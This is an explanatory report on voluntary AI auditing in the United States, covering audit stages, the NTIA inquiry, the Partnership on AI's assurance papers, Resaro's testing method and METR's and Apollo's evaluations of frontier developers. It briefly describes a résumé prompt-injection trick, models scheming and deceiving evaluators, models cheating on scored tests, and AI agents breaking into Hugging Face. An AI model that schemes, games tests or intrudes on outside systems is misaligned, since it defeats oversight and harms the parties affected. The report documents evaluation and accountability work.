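# Voluntary AI Audits in the United States: How Private Bodies Conduct Them and Where They Fall Short

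## What is an AI audit, and when is it voluntary?

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. Much of the vocabulary comes from accounting, where outside firms examine companies' books and publish opinions on them. An audit is voluntary when no law requires it, so the company decides whether it happens, who carries it out and on what terms. AI audits in the United States are usually voluntary. An audit is still voluntary if a company has publicly promised to commission it, as AI companies did under the White House accord of 2026.

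Few US laws require AI audits. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Illinois passed a statute in July 2026 that requires large frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to undergo a yearly outside audit from 2028. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), which surveys the state and federal measures, also describes a California act of September 2026. Under that act, a state agency designates organisations as fit to verify AI systems, but no developer or user of AI has to hire one.

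Audits are one part of AI assurance, which Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* defines as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is, but sources use the terms differently. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), written for the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, reserves "audit" for independent evaluations. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) use "audit" for a search for failings that looks mainly at a system's results after deployment, while assurance also covers how people built the system and aims to improve it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" for an examination that covers a company's governance and security practices as well as its models.

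### Neighbouring terms, on one example

A vendor might build a résumé-screening tool on a frontier developer's language model and sell it to an employer, who uses it to rate applicants and interviews those who score above a cut-off.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Suppose a tester gives a résumé-screening tool 1,000 résumés from men and 1,000 from equally qualified women, and the tool selects 200 of the men and 150 of the women, or 20 and 15 per cent. The impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, is 0.15/0.20 = 0.75. The evaluation produces this ratio, and an audit compares it with a criterion. The auditor first checks that the test résumés resemble real applications and that the vendor supplied the version now in use. If the auditor and the vendor have agreed on a minimum ratio of 0.8, the auditor then reports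 that the tool falls short. If they had agreed on 0.7, the same evidence would have supported a pass.

Red-teaming is a structured search for flaws, usually by people who act as attackers. For example, a red team might hide a line of white text in a résumé telling the model to award full marks. If the trick works, the vendor has found a definite flaw, but if it fails, a more inventive team might still find one. Red-teaming can therefore contribute evidence to an audit, but it is a poor substitute for one.

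An impact assessment usually comes before an audit and stays inside the organisation. Before buying the tool, the employer writes down whom it could harm, how badly, and what a rejected applicant could do about it. Kim and colleagues class such assessments as instruments that organisations use mainly to govern themselves. An auditor may later check whether the employer did what the assessment proposed.

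Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a product or management system meets a named standard. Goodman notes that it presupposes an independent evaluation. An attestation is an accountant's formal opinion on a company's statement about its own controls. The SOC 2 reports that software vendors give to customers are a familiar example. Accreditation is a higher body's formal recognition that a certifier is competent and impartial.

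### Who does the auditing

The vendor can audit its own résumé tool. Its staff can read the code, the training data and the complaints log without asking anyone, and Goodman judged internal evaluation more mature than independent evaluation. But Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* recounts a keynote in which Rumman Chowdhury of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence objected to firms writing and grading their own tests. Requiring firms to publish their internal reviews would not easily fix this. The trade group BSA warned NTIA that such a requirement may make the reviews less thorough.

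The employer can audit the vendor before signing or renewing a contract, when it has leverage as a customer. But Kalkar and colleagues point out that firms deploying other companies' AI rarely have the developer information that a proper test requires.

A third-party auditor belongs to neither the company nor its customers. The company may well choose and pay the auditor, so the label does not establish independence. The advocacy groups Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC call auditing by contracted vendors "second-party", while Kim and colleagues apply "third-party" to anyone outside the team that designs, builds and deploys the system. Read literally, that definition would include another department of the same firm.

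Several kinds of private body are involved in third-party auditing, and some never examine a system. METR, a non-profit, tests frontier models and has begun to test developers' internal safeguards. BABL AI, a consultancy, audits hiring tools. The Frontier Model Forum, a coalition of frontier developers, publishes guidance on how its members use outside assessors.

| Kind of body | Example | Does it audit? | Main product |
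|---|---|---|---|
| Convening body | Partnership on AI | No | Guidance and meetings |
| Non-profit evaluator | METR | Sometimes; much of its work is evaluation | Test results and reviews |
| Consultancy | BABL AI | Yes, for a fee | Audit reports |
| Certification firm | Underwriters Laboratories (consumer products) | Yes, against a named standard | Certificates |
| Sector coalition | Frontier Model Forum | No | Guidance for members |

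The boundary between evaluating and auditing is blurred in the non-profit row. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer can support. They count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at the lowest level, AAL-1. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) calls the overall landscape fragmented and largely ad hoc.

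### Model, product or organisation

An auditor of the résumé tool could examine the underlying language model, the deployed product, or the vendor's organisation. A model audit would examine the language model regardless of what is built on it. A product audit would examine the tool as this employer has configured it, with the employer's cut-off and applicants. An organisational audit would examine who at the vendor signs off new releases, what happens to complaints, and whether anyone with authority reads the test results.

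Specialists disagree about whether audits should emphasize a model's specific uses or the model itself. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding tied to a defined version of a model in a defined use. They note that the same model may screen job applicants and draft emails, and that perhaps only the screening warrants an outside check. Brundage and colleagues emphasize the underlying model, because repairing it improves every product built on it. They hold that an audit of a company that builds on a model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too. They also warn against "abstraction errors", such as testing one component and drawing conclusions about the whole company.

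The product audit matters most to a rejected applicant. The impact ratio of 0.75 depends on the employer's cut-off and on who applied, so auditors could not have calculated it by examining the model alone. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this limit by calling for checks at the point of use in addition to their own proposal.

### The stages of an audit, and who decides at each

Auditors follow no single binding procedure, but most audits go through the same ten stages, from contract to re-test. Where no law applies, the company being audited controls most of these stages.

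ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work outside financial statements, distinguishes the party responsible for the thing being examined from the engaging party, who commissions the work. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* explains that the engaging party may be a regulator, a third party or the responsible party itself. In a voluntary audit it is commonly the company itself, which therefore picks the auditor and negotiates the fee and confidentiality terms. Frontier developers also decide for themselves whether to bring in an outside evaluator at all. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide for external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework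 25 per cent for third-party replication of evaluations, because the developer promised to work with outsiders only where it deemed that necessary.

Next, the parties set the scope, meaning the systems, risks, period and questions the audit covers. The vendor can limit it to sex discrimination in one version of the tool and leave out age, race and disability. An auditor who objects can decline the job but has little other power at this point. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen the scope when they find something unexpected, because a narrow scope lets a company technically keep its commitments without fulfilling their purpose.

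Audit criteria are the written requirements against which the auditor judges the evidence. Goodman says an audit should examine whether the system performs as claimed, whether it keeps risk to an acceptable level, whether the data are sound, what controls surround it, and how openly the company documents it. Few of these criteria have a set threshold for passing. Many technical standards describe how to measure a risk but don't define an acceptable level, so the company and the auditor agree on one themselves. Open MIC, a shareholder-advocacy group, told NTIA that without mandatory standards, companies have a reason to commission assessments for show. This is usually called audit washing, which means using a weak or narrow audit to suggest that a system is safer or fairer than the audit established.

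The company decides how much access the auditor gets. The vendor may let the auditor only send résumés through the ordinary interface, or it may give the auditor access to its logs, training data and staff. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers of large models also decide who gets access and in what form.

The auditor has the most say during testing, within the access the company allowed. Kalkar and colleagues propose that auditors record their questions and methods before they start and give reasons for any later change. According to the Frontier Model Forum, outside assessors may re-run or review a developer's own tests, apply their own methods to the same safety claims, or contribute expertise or labor. An assessor that contributes labor is working as part of the developer's team, so its involvement is weak evidence that anyone checked the developer. Evidence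 about process comes largely from people. Kim and colleagues wrote interview questions for everyone from managers to end users and a rubric for grading a system against good practice, then tried both on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing.

The auditor then writes draft findings and shows them to the company, which may correct errors of fact, supply missing context or dispute a conclusion. The contract determines whether the auditor makes the final decision on what the findings say. Brundage and colleagues propose documenting the company's objections and, where appropriate, including them in the final record, so that readers can see how the auditor dealt with them.

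The contract also determines what the public learns from the report. Charnock and colleagues write that this can be nothing, only a statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed account. They recommend that the auditor keep editorial control and that the developer have only a narrow right to remove sensitive information.

The company decides whether to fix the problems an audit finds. If the vendor decides that 0.75 is acceptable, the auditor cannot make it change the tool, and the employer may never hear of the finding unless the contract provides for disclosure. A re-test would show whether a repair worked and whether it broke something else, but the company must order that too. Kalkar and colleagues propose that auditors state what evidence would prove a fault has been fixed, and that unresolved faults stay visible in the record. According to Brundage and colleagues, a change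 to the model or its settings can make even a sound conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

Outsiders can also test a public product without a contract or an invitation. They can then choose their own questions and publish without anyone's permission. However, they see only what any user sees, and they risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats, a problem that *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* also records.

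### The NTIA inquiry of 2023–24

People already disagreed about how much AI auditing to leave to companies when NTIA, which advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, opened an inquiry in April 2023. It asked the public 34 questions and received more than 1,440 comments, about 1,250 from individuals and about 175 from organisations. About 48 per cent of the organisations were from industry, 37 per cent were advocacy non-profits and 15 per cent were research bodies.

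NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (March 2024) reports that many commenters insisted on mandatory accountability measures, others thought voluntary commitments to audits or similar evaluations would suffice, and many took positions in between. It does not give the number in each group. Commenters who wanted mandatory measures were less united on audits than this summary suggests. The AFL-CIO, a trade union federation, asked for compulsory audits. Anthropic asked for compulsory adversarial testing before release, and the accounting firm PwC asked for a requirement to disclose outside assurance or explain that none had been done. Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC distrusted any regime that relied mainly on auditing, which they expected to strengthen the largest firms.

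The US Chamber of Commerce, the Business Roundtable, the Consumer Technology Association and others favored a voluntary approach. OpenAI agreed with them on pre-deployment testing, though Goodman also records that the company supported licensing for future, more capable models.

Opponents of a mandate pointed to the cost, which the Chamber put at hundreds of thousands of dollars, and to the lack of standards. HRPA, a human-resources group, argued that there was no mature and accepted standard for judging bias in AI systems, an objection that would apply to the résumé tool. Supporters replied that companies have little reason to buy an outside audit unless a law or a client demands one, and that market pressure, if it has any effect, favours lax audits. The lack of standards supports voluntary audits less than it seems to, because without an accepted standard a voluntary audit is just as hard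 to interpret as a mandatory one.

NTIA recommended that federal agencies require independent evaluation of high-risk systems where needed. It conceded that mandatory audits for all such systems might not yet be feasible because the field was immature, but it expected that requirements, delayed if necessary, would help the field mature. The head of NTIA singled out systems that directly affect physical safety or health. On the day NTIA published its report, Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation responded in ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024) that voluntary frameworks adapt faster and that policy should encourage businesses to hire developers rather than auditors. In 2026, Illinois enacted a law requiring annual audits of frontier developers. A federal bill with a similar requirement, introduced the same month, was still a proposal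 in October.

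## What does the Partnership on AI do?

The Partnership on AI is a non-profit that brings together technology companies, universities, advocacy groups and foundations and publishes guidance on AI. It is not an auditor, though it has written a good deal about auditing and is easily mistaken for one. Partnership on AI's *Our Partners* lists what members do: they attend meetings, help staff write guidance, sit on steering committees, apply the guidance in their own organisations, and help inform the public and policymakers. None of these activities involves examining a company against stated criteria.

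The Partnership's own descriptions of its work mention no audit of a company. Its *Annual Report 2025* covers publications, events, committees and new partners. In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026), which covers 2024, the organisation described its programmes as research, writing, dialogue, education, conferences and events. Its income also suggests that it does not audit companies. Auditors usually charge fees, and a US charity that sells services reports the proceeds as program service revenue. According to ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, a summary of the charity's tax filings, the Partnership earned no such revenue between 2017 and 2024 except $350,000 in 2022 and $50,000 in 2023. The summary does not give the purpose of those two sums, and a charity could audit for free, so the figures alone do not rule out audits. But it seems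 unlikely that the Partnership audited a company without either announcing the audit or charging for it.

### Founders, money and board

VentureBeat (2020) reports that Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership in September 2016. Campus Technology's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* (2017) reports that Apple took its board seat a little later, when Tom Gruber, who worked on its Siri assistant, joined along with six others. They included Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI and now the head of Anthropic. The Partnership is a 501(c)(3) organisation, a US charity whose donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income.

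In 2024 the Partnership on AI took in $9.02 million, spent $8.37 million and had 28 employees. Contributions made up 93 per cent of its revenue, and most of the rest was rent. In its 2025 annual report, the Partnership said 53 per cent of its revenue came from corporations and 47 per cent from philanthropy.

The MacArthur Foundation's *Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society* records a 2025 grant of $750,000 for general operations, spread over a little more than three years. In May 2026 the Partnership on AI (2026) announced $500,000 from Humanity AI, a pooled fund set up by ten foundations, including MacArthur and Ford. Every for-profit partner also makes a yearly contribution, so the easiest way to identify corporate funders is from the partner list. The 2025 list includes Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

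Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* sets out a rule meant to keep corporate money from influencing the organization's work. "Primary corporate funding" is always general operating support, given as non-earmarked charitable contributions, so a company cannot use it to commission a particular report or buy a service. The word "primary" leaves some doubt about whether a company may also give a second, restricted gift.

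The rule deals with only one kind of influence, since a donor that dislikes the Partnership's conclusions can still decline to give the next year. The Partnership ran a deficit every year from 2019 to 2023, and its net assets fell from $13.9 million to $6.6 million before a surplus in 2024. It would therefore have reason to take a threat to withhold money seriously, though none of this shows that any company has made one.

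The Partnership on AI's bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profits. The directors approve the overall strategy and every new partner, but they do not decide the conclusions of individual projects. The Partnership reported 19 voting directors at the end of 2024, an odd number, so either one director belonged to neither group or the two groups were slightly unequal. It classed 17 of the 19 as independent. On a US tax return, a director's independence depends on their pay from the charity and their dealings with it, and an employee of a corporate donor can qualify.

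In 2026 Jatin Aythora, who runs research and development at the BBC, succeeded Apple's Jerremy Holland as chair of the Partnership on AI. The partnership named Prem Natarajan of the bank Capital One and Nicol Turner Lee, founder of the AI Equity Lab, as vice-chairs. Its partner page reported 142 member organisations in June 2026, while a paper from May reported 145 in 19 countries.

### Guidance without inspection

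A company joins the Partnership on AI by applying, winning the board's approval and making the yearly donation. The published membership terms do not require members to adopt any particular recommendation, and they provide for no inspections and no penalties for ignoring the guidance. The Partnership's three best-known instruments work within these terms.

ABOUT ML is a documentation project. A team that follows it records where its data came from, what the system is for, how the team tested it and where it is likely to fail. For the vendor of the résumé tool in the previous section, the record would include the test on 2,000 résumés and the impact ratio of 0.75. That record would be useful to an auditor, but the vendor writes it, and nobody at the Partnership could tell if the vendor left out the ratio.

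The synthetic media framework covers images, sound and video made or altered with AI. It asks supporters to adopt practices such as telling audiences when content is synthetic. Supporters then write case studies of how they applied the framework. The Partnership on AI says eighteen organisations have submitted case studies. The final round came from Google and two civil society groups, Meedan and Code for Africa. The Partnership's staff analysed the case studies and published the lessons.

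Of the three instruments, the published case study comes closest to a check. Unlike a pledge, it commits a company to an account of events that journalists and competitors can dispute. But the company supplies the facts. If it labelled its synthetic videos in the case it wrote up but not elsewhere, the Partnership's analysts would need another source to find out.

The foundation model guidance is for developers of large general-purpose models that others use to build products. Its recommendations depend on how capable a model is and how openly the developer releases it. In 2025 the Partnership published *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a progress report on how providers record what their models do after release and the obstacles they face. A survey like this can show how widely developers have adopted a practice, but checking whether one developer's documentation is accurate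 would require comparing it with that developer's systems and logs.

A member that drops one of these practices risks some embarrassment among its peers. The guidance has more force when a regulator, standards body or customer writes it into its own requirements. The Partnership tries to reach such bodies. For example, it took part in shaping the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

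### The 2026 series on assurance

In 2026 the Partnership took up auditing in a series of papers that followed consultations through 2025. The first, *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem*, describes what a working system of outside checks would need. The system would need, at its base, written expectations to judge against, methods for judging, and skilled people to do it, who may sell their services or work as independent researchers. Information must also pass between them and reach governments and affected communities as well as buyers.

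The Partnership on AI drew twelve recommendations from this map, all for policymakers. Among other things, it recommends that governments create rules that give outside assurers the access they need, support civil society groups in standards work, and review how their own purchasing could help the field. The Partnership also holds that assurance matters most for the system, meaning the product in its setting, rather than for the underlying model. That puts it closer to Kalkar and colleagues than to Brundage and colleagues in the dispute over what auditors should examine.

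Partnership on AI's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* (2026), a companion paper on developing countries, also warns that a toxic-language benchmark built in a Western setting may miss the coded words people use to express hatred elsewhere. A system could then score well because the test did not detect the problem.

*Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers*, the second paper in Partnership on AI's main series, was published in March 2026. It proposes building trust in assurers by governing them much as other professions govern themselves. Policymakers would prioritize a skills framework and professional standards. Overseeing bodies would regularly test assurers against the framework, require continued training and keep public registers of members. They would also take complaints, protect whistleblowers, arrange peer review and publish the outcomes of disciplinary cases. Assurers would have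 to carry professional indemnity insurance once insurers offer suitable cover. The paper also recommends that professional associations vet applicants, investigate alleged violations and expel members where appropriate.

The Partnership suggests that associations consider terms giving overseers access to client information. This may be its most important proposal, because without such terms, a client's confidentiality agreement might prevent a disciplinary panel from seeing the evidence it needs to investigate a careless audit.

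Removing an assurer from a register would hurt its business only if clients checked the register or a law required them to use it. Otherwise, the firm could keep selling audits to companies that wanted a lenient one. The third paper discusses this question of demand, including the role insurers might play. A later part of the project covers the period after AI systems are released, when assurers have done little work. Pratt reports in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust* that assurers at a 2026 workshop said most of their activity had focused on systems before deployment.

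### Resaro's method, on a ministry's chatbot

Resaro, a testing firm based in Singapore and Munich, led the fourth paper, *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance*, which it launched at a closed-door event in Singapore on 19 May (Resaro, 2026). The paper compares buying an AI system with buying a car. A car buyer can look up stopping distances and independent crash ratings, while the buyer of an AI system typically gets a demonstration and a benchmark score that may not describe the whole product. As a remedy, Resaro proposes its own AI Solutions Quality Index (ASQI), which typically grades a system on about fifteen qualities.

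One of its cases comes from the interior ministry of the German state of Baden-Württemberg, which for years had published the state's crime figures as a PDF several hundred pages long. In 2026 the ministry wanted to let citizens ask a chatbot questions, which it would answer by finding the relevant passages and writing a response from them. The launch was due only weeks before a state election, so a wrong crime figure could have done real damage.

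The first step in ASQI is to define what "good" means for the particular use. Here, this produced twelve quality indicators, which covered factual accuracy, bias and toxic language, efficiency, and how well the chatbot handled misspellings, repeated questions and off-topic questions. They also covered resistance to prompt injection, in which a user types instructions designed to override the chatbot's own. Where possible, Resaro defines the underlying tasks using recognised catalogues, so that testers can reuse an indicator on another product.

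Next, Resaro phrases each indicator as a question with five possible answers, labelled A to E, which range from inadequate to state of the art. The wording has to be plain enough for an official with no technical training to understand and exact enough for an engineer to turn into a test.

Each indicator then needs tests that a computer can run and repeat. To test accuracy, a tester might ask in twenty ways how many burglaries there were in a given year and compare the answers with the published table. ASQI calls for realistic tasks and a set-up close to the live system, because a chatbot that does well on neatly worded questions can still do badly on the ones people actually type.

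Resaro ran the tests on its own platform. ASQI has separate grades and no overall score. If a chatbot reached the top level for accuracy and the bottom level for resistance to prompt injection, an average would put it in the middle. A minister reading that average would not learn that someone could make the chatbot invent crime figures.

The twelve grades formed the core of the recommendation to the minister, who had to decide whether to launch the chatbot. Ministry staff also examined individual tests, down to single prompts, to see where the chatbot reached its limits and whether those cases mattered. Resaro writes that the chatbot has since performed as expected.

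That verdict comes from the firm that did the testing, and its written account omits all twelve grades and the levels that the ministry required. Under ASQI, the organisation deploying a system decides what is good enough, so the grades on their own are an evaluation rather than an audit. If an organisation that wants to launch a system sets the required levels after seeing the grades, the method does little to stop it from choosing levels the system already meets.

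A second case, a question-and-answer tool for lawyers, is better evidence that the method can find faults. Resaro measured correctness, the share of claims in a reference answer that also appear in the tool's answer, and faithfulness, the share of the tool's own claims that the retrieved sources support. A tool can score high on one and low on the other. If a reference answer contains ten claims and the tool's answer consists of four of them, all supported, its faithfulness is 4/4 = 1 and its correctness is 4/10 = 0.4. Resaro found that the tool scored high on faithfulness but often failed to retrieve the most relevant cases and statutes in its database. A lawyer could have received an answer with sound citations that omitted the leading case. The engineers learned from this that they needed to work on the search component rather than the text generator.

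### Who guided the series

The Partnership's AI Assurance Working Group and its Policy Steering Committee guided the project. The Partnership on AI names all 21 members of the working group and their employers, which fall roughly into these groups:

| Kind of employer | Employers | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that build or use AI products | Microsoft, Intuit, Adobe, Mastercard | 6 |
| Suppliers of evaluation, auditing or governance tools | Credo AI, Eticas, Resaro, Asenion, Humane Intelligence | 6 |
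| Research and advocacy bodies | Brookings Institution, Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla, EqualAI | 5 |
| Government | UK technology department, UK AI Security Institute | 2 |
| Other | A&O Shearman (a law firm), AIQI Consortium | 2 |

Of the 21, 12 work for organisations that might undergo or conduct audits. There is a good case for including them. People who run tests know which documents clients withhold and which measurements fail in practice, and people at Microsoft know what an outsider would need to understand its systems. Without them, a group might well recommend audits that nobody could carry out.

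Their employers also stand to gain or lose by the result. If governments write assurance into their purchasing rules, firms that sell assurance get more customers. The recommended public discipline, compulsory insurance and regular tests of competence would all cost those firms money, but even these could suit an established firm, since a small newcomer would find them harder to afford.

The developers' interest shows most clearly in what the recommendations in the first two papers omit. They address policymakers, overseeing bodies, funders, assurers and their associations, but none asks AI developers, including the Partnership's own members, to commission an outside audit or open their systems to one now. The recommendations leave it to governments to arrange access for assurers. The argument from context is a good reason to emphasize systems over models, and Kalkar and colleagues reached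 a similar view separately, even if the emphasis might also seem convenient for companies that supply models to others.

Resaro has the most direct stake. It belongs to the Partnership and, as a business, owes the yearly contribution. Its representative in the working group, Sebastian Hallensleben, is also listed with CEN/CENELEC, the European standards bodies. Resaro presents the series as a collaboration with the Partnership on AI, and in the fourth paper it recommends its own method, ASQI, illustrated only with its own cases. It is preparing ASQI for standardisation at ETSI, another European standards body. The paper states that Resaro led it and that it gives a partner's perspective, so an attentive reader can discount its claims accordingly. A comparison of ASQI with a rival method, run by someone else on the same chatbot, would be much stronger evidence.

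The Partnership on AI's conflict-of-interest policy may not cover members of an advisory working group. According to the Partnership's tax return, the policy requires directors, officers, key employees and members of committees with powers delegated by the board to disclose financial interests. It would therefore apply to a working group only if the board had delegated powers to that group. Listing the members' employers helps readers spot possible conflicts, but they cannot tell from a list who argued for which recommendation.

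### Access Now's resignation

In October 2020 the digital rights organisation Access Now left the Partnership after about a year as a member. In its resignation letter, it wrote that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" there. Access Now had joined hoping to influence how companies behave, but it did not find that the Partnership had changed its corporate members' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically.

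Access Now also objected to what the Partnership produced. It wanted human rights impact assessments and outright bans on some technologies, including facial recognition that enables mass surveillance. It argued that the members' views differed so widely that the resulting documents were of little use to an organisation with firm positions. VentureBeat pointed out, for example, that Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known sellers of facial recognition, while fellow members such as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had led or supported bans. The Partnership published an educational resource on facial recognition and took no position on whether anyone should use it, though it had opposed the use of algorithms to assess defendants before trial.

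Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, replied through VentureBeat that changing an industry takes time and that the organisation had run programmes for only two years. On facial recognition, she said it chose case by case where it could have the most effect. She saw early signs of change among corporate members and cited Facebook and Microsoft's participation in a deepfake detection challenge. She also pointed to the Partnership's work on fairness and transparency but declined to name the companies involved. Her reply does little to answer the complaint, because a company can join a technical challenge without changing its own products, and outsiders cannot check improvements at unnamed companies.

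The Partnership has made some changes since then. VentureBeat noted in 2020 that it rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers, but it now names everyone in the assurance working group. The synthetic media case studies attribute particular practices to named companies. According to Partnership on AI's *Announcements*, it launched the SAIGE Council, a panel of outside experts meant to support its "Excellence and Independence", in October 2025, and a European steering committee followed in December. These changes give outsiders more information and more chances to advise. They do not resolve Access Now's main complaint, because they do not oblige companies to consult civil society or act on its advice.

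Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch were partners in 2020 but are not on the 2025 partner list. They may have left for reasons unrelated to Access Now's. The ACLU is still a partner, and so is AI Now, one of the three groups that warned NTIA against relying mainly on audits.

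## How do outside evaluators examine a frontier AI developer?

A few research organisations do much of the outside evaluation of frontier AI developers, and the best known are METR and Apollo Research. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center and became independent at the end of 2023. It says it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo Research, based in London, specialises in tests for scheming, in which a model pursues a goal of its own while misleading the people who oversee it.

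METR has been wary of the word "audit", writing in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless count one of its reviews as an audit, and the label fits some of METR's work better than the rest. When METR reviews a company's risk report, it applies criteria, such as whether the evidence supports the conclusion. When it investigates why a group of AI agents misbehaved, it tries to answer questions but doesn't judge whether the company meets a requirement.

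### From the invitation to the published report

Developers usually initiate outside evaluations. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse its agents' behaviour after the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, in July 2026. Anthropic has gone further by setting up a continuing arrangement. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was receiving "employee-like access" and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

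The two sides then agree on the questions, the material, the working time and the developer's rights over the text. Time is often short. METR had about ten days with OpenAI's o1 models before their release in 2024. It saw many failures that a better test set-up might have fixed, so it could not put a confident upper limit on what the models could do. OpenAI at first planned to give the Hugging Face investigators two days on its premises, but later invited them back twice. By contrast, METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026.

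The developer reads the draft before publication, and its rights over the draft have varied considerably. After METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, staff member Lucas Sato wrote in a forum comment that the public version omitted some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, details of an "assurance checklist", and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He said the cuts did not affect the conclusions or the tone, and that company review was reasonable for a document that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

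In their October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the text. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But if a company vetoed a review, the public would probably never hear of it. A series of published reviews without redactions is therefore weak evidence that developers don't interfere.

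METR obtained better terms for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material and whether a finding depended on it.

Anthropic says it withholds some material because it could help malicious actors, and some, such as information about computing power and training, because it is commercially sensitive. It presents deep access for evaluators as a substitute for publication. The evaluators see the evidence and share what they can of it, along with their reasoned conclusions. This works only to the extent that readers trust the evaluators' judgement.

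Developers sometimes publish an outside evaluator's findings in their own documents. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it, even inside the company. Anthropic included this advice in the model's system card, a document released with a model that describes how it was tested. Anthropic wrote that it believed it had since largely fixed the problem, and it released a later version.

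### Testing a model, reviewing a report, investigating an incident

Tests before release measure what a model can do and what it tends to do. METR published summaries of such tests for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. To calculate it, METR collects software tasks, records or estimates how long skilled people need for each, and has the model attempt them. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If a model completes nearly all ten-minute tasks, half of the four-hour tasks and very few that take a person a week, its time horizon is four hours.

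A raw score can mislead because models sometimes cheat by exploiting flaws in how a test is scored. METR's *June-August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes how the organisation caught such cheating by monitoring the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. Evaluators can do this only if the developer gives them access to that text. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

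Tests before release miss models that a company uses only internally. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible for the break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. A rule requiring outside testing before every release would not have covered that model.

In a risk-report review, an outside evaluator checks a developer's written argument that some risk is low. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is an early example. Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public version left out. METR warned that its own practices at the time would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

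Later reviews suggest that METR is willing to disagree with the company that invited it. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI systems taking over AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility, which became important later in the year, that AI could speed up research substantially well before it could do all of it.

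Reviewers may still see only what the developer selects. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR received some of this evidence, partly through other collaborations, and did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

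An incident investigation starts after something has gone wrong. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises METR's July 2026 proposal that companies systematically log misbehaviour by their AI systems and examine the most serious cases in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work or at least review it. The investigations would ask what "motives" lay behind the behaviour and how training and deployment had produced those motives.

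| Engagement | Main question | What the outsider works from | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | What can the model do, and what does it tend to do? | The model, sometimes with its reasoning | Models that the company never releases |
| Risk-report review | Does the evidence support the company's conclusion? | The company's report and supporting data | Evidence that the company did not collect or share |
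| Incident investigation | What happened, and why? | Logs, transcripts and staff | Events outside the agreed dates and questions |

Some of METR's work does not fit neatly into this table. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four competitors (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) took part in a single pilot on the risks from agents they use internally. In October 2026 METR also published the results of a three-week stress test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents.

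### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

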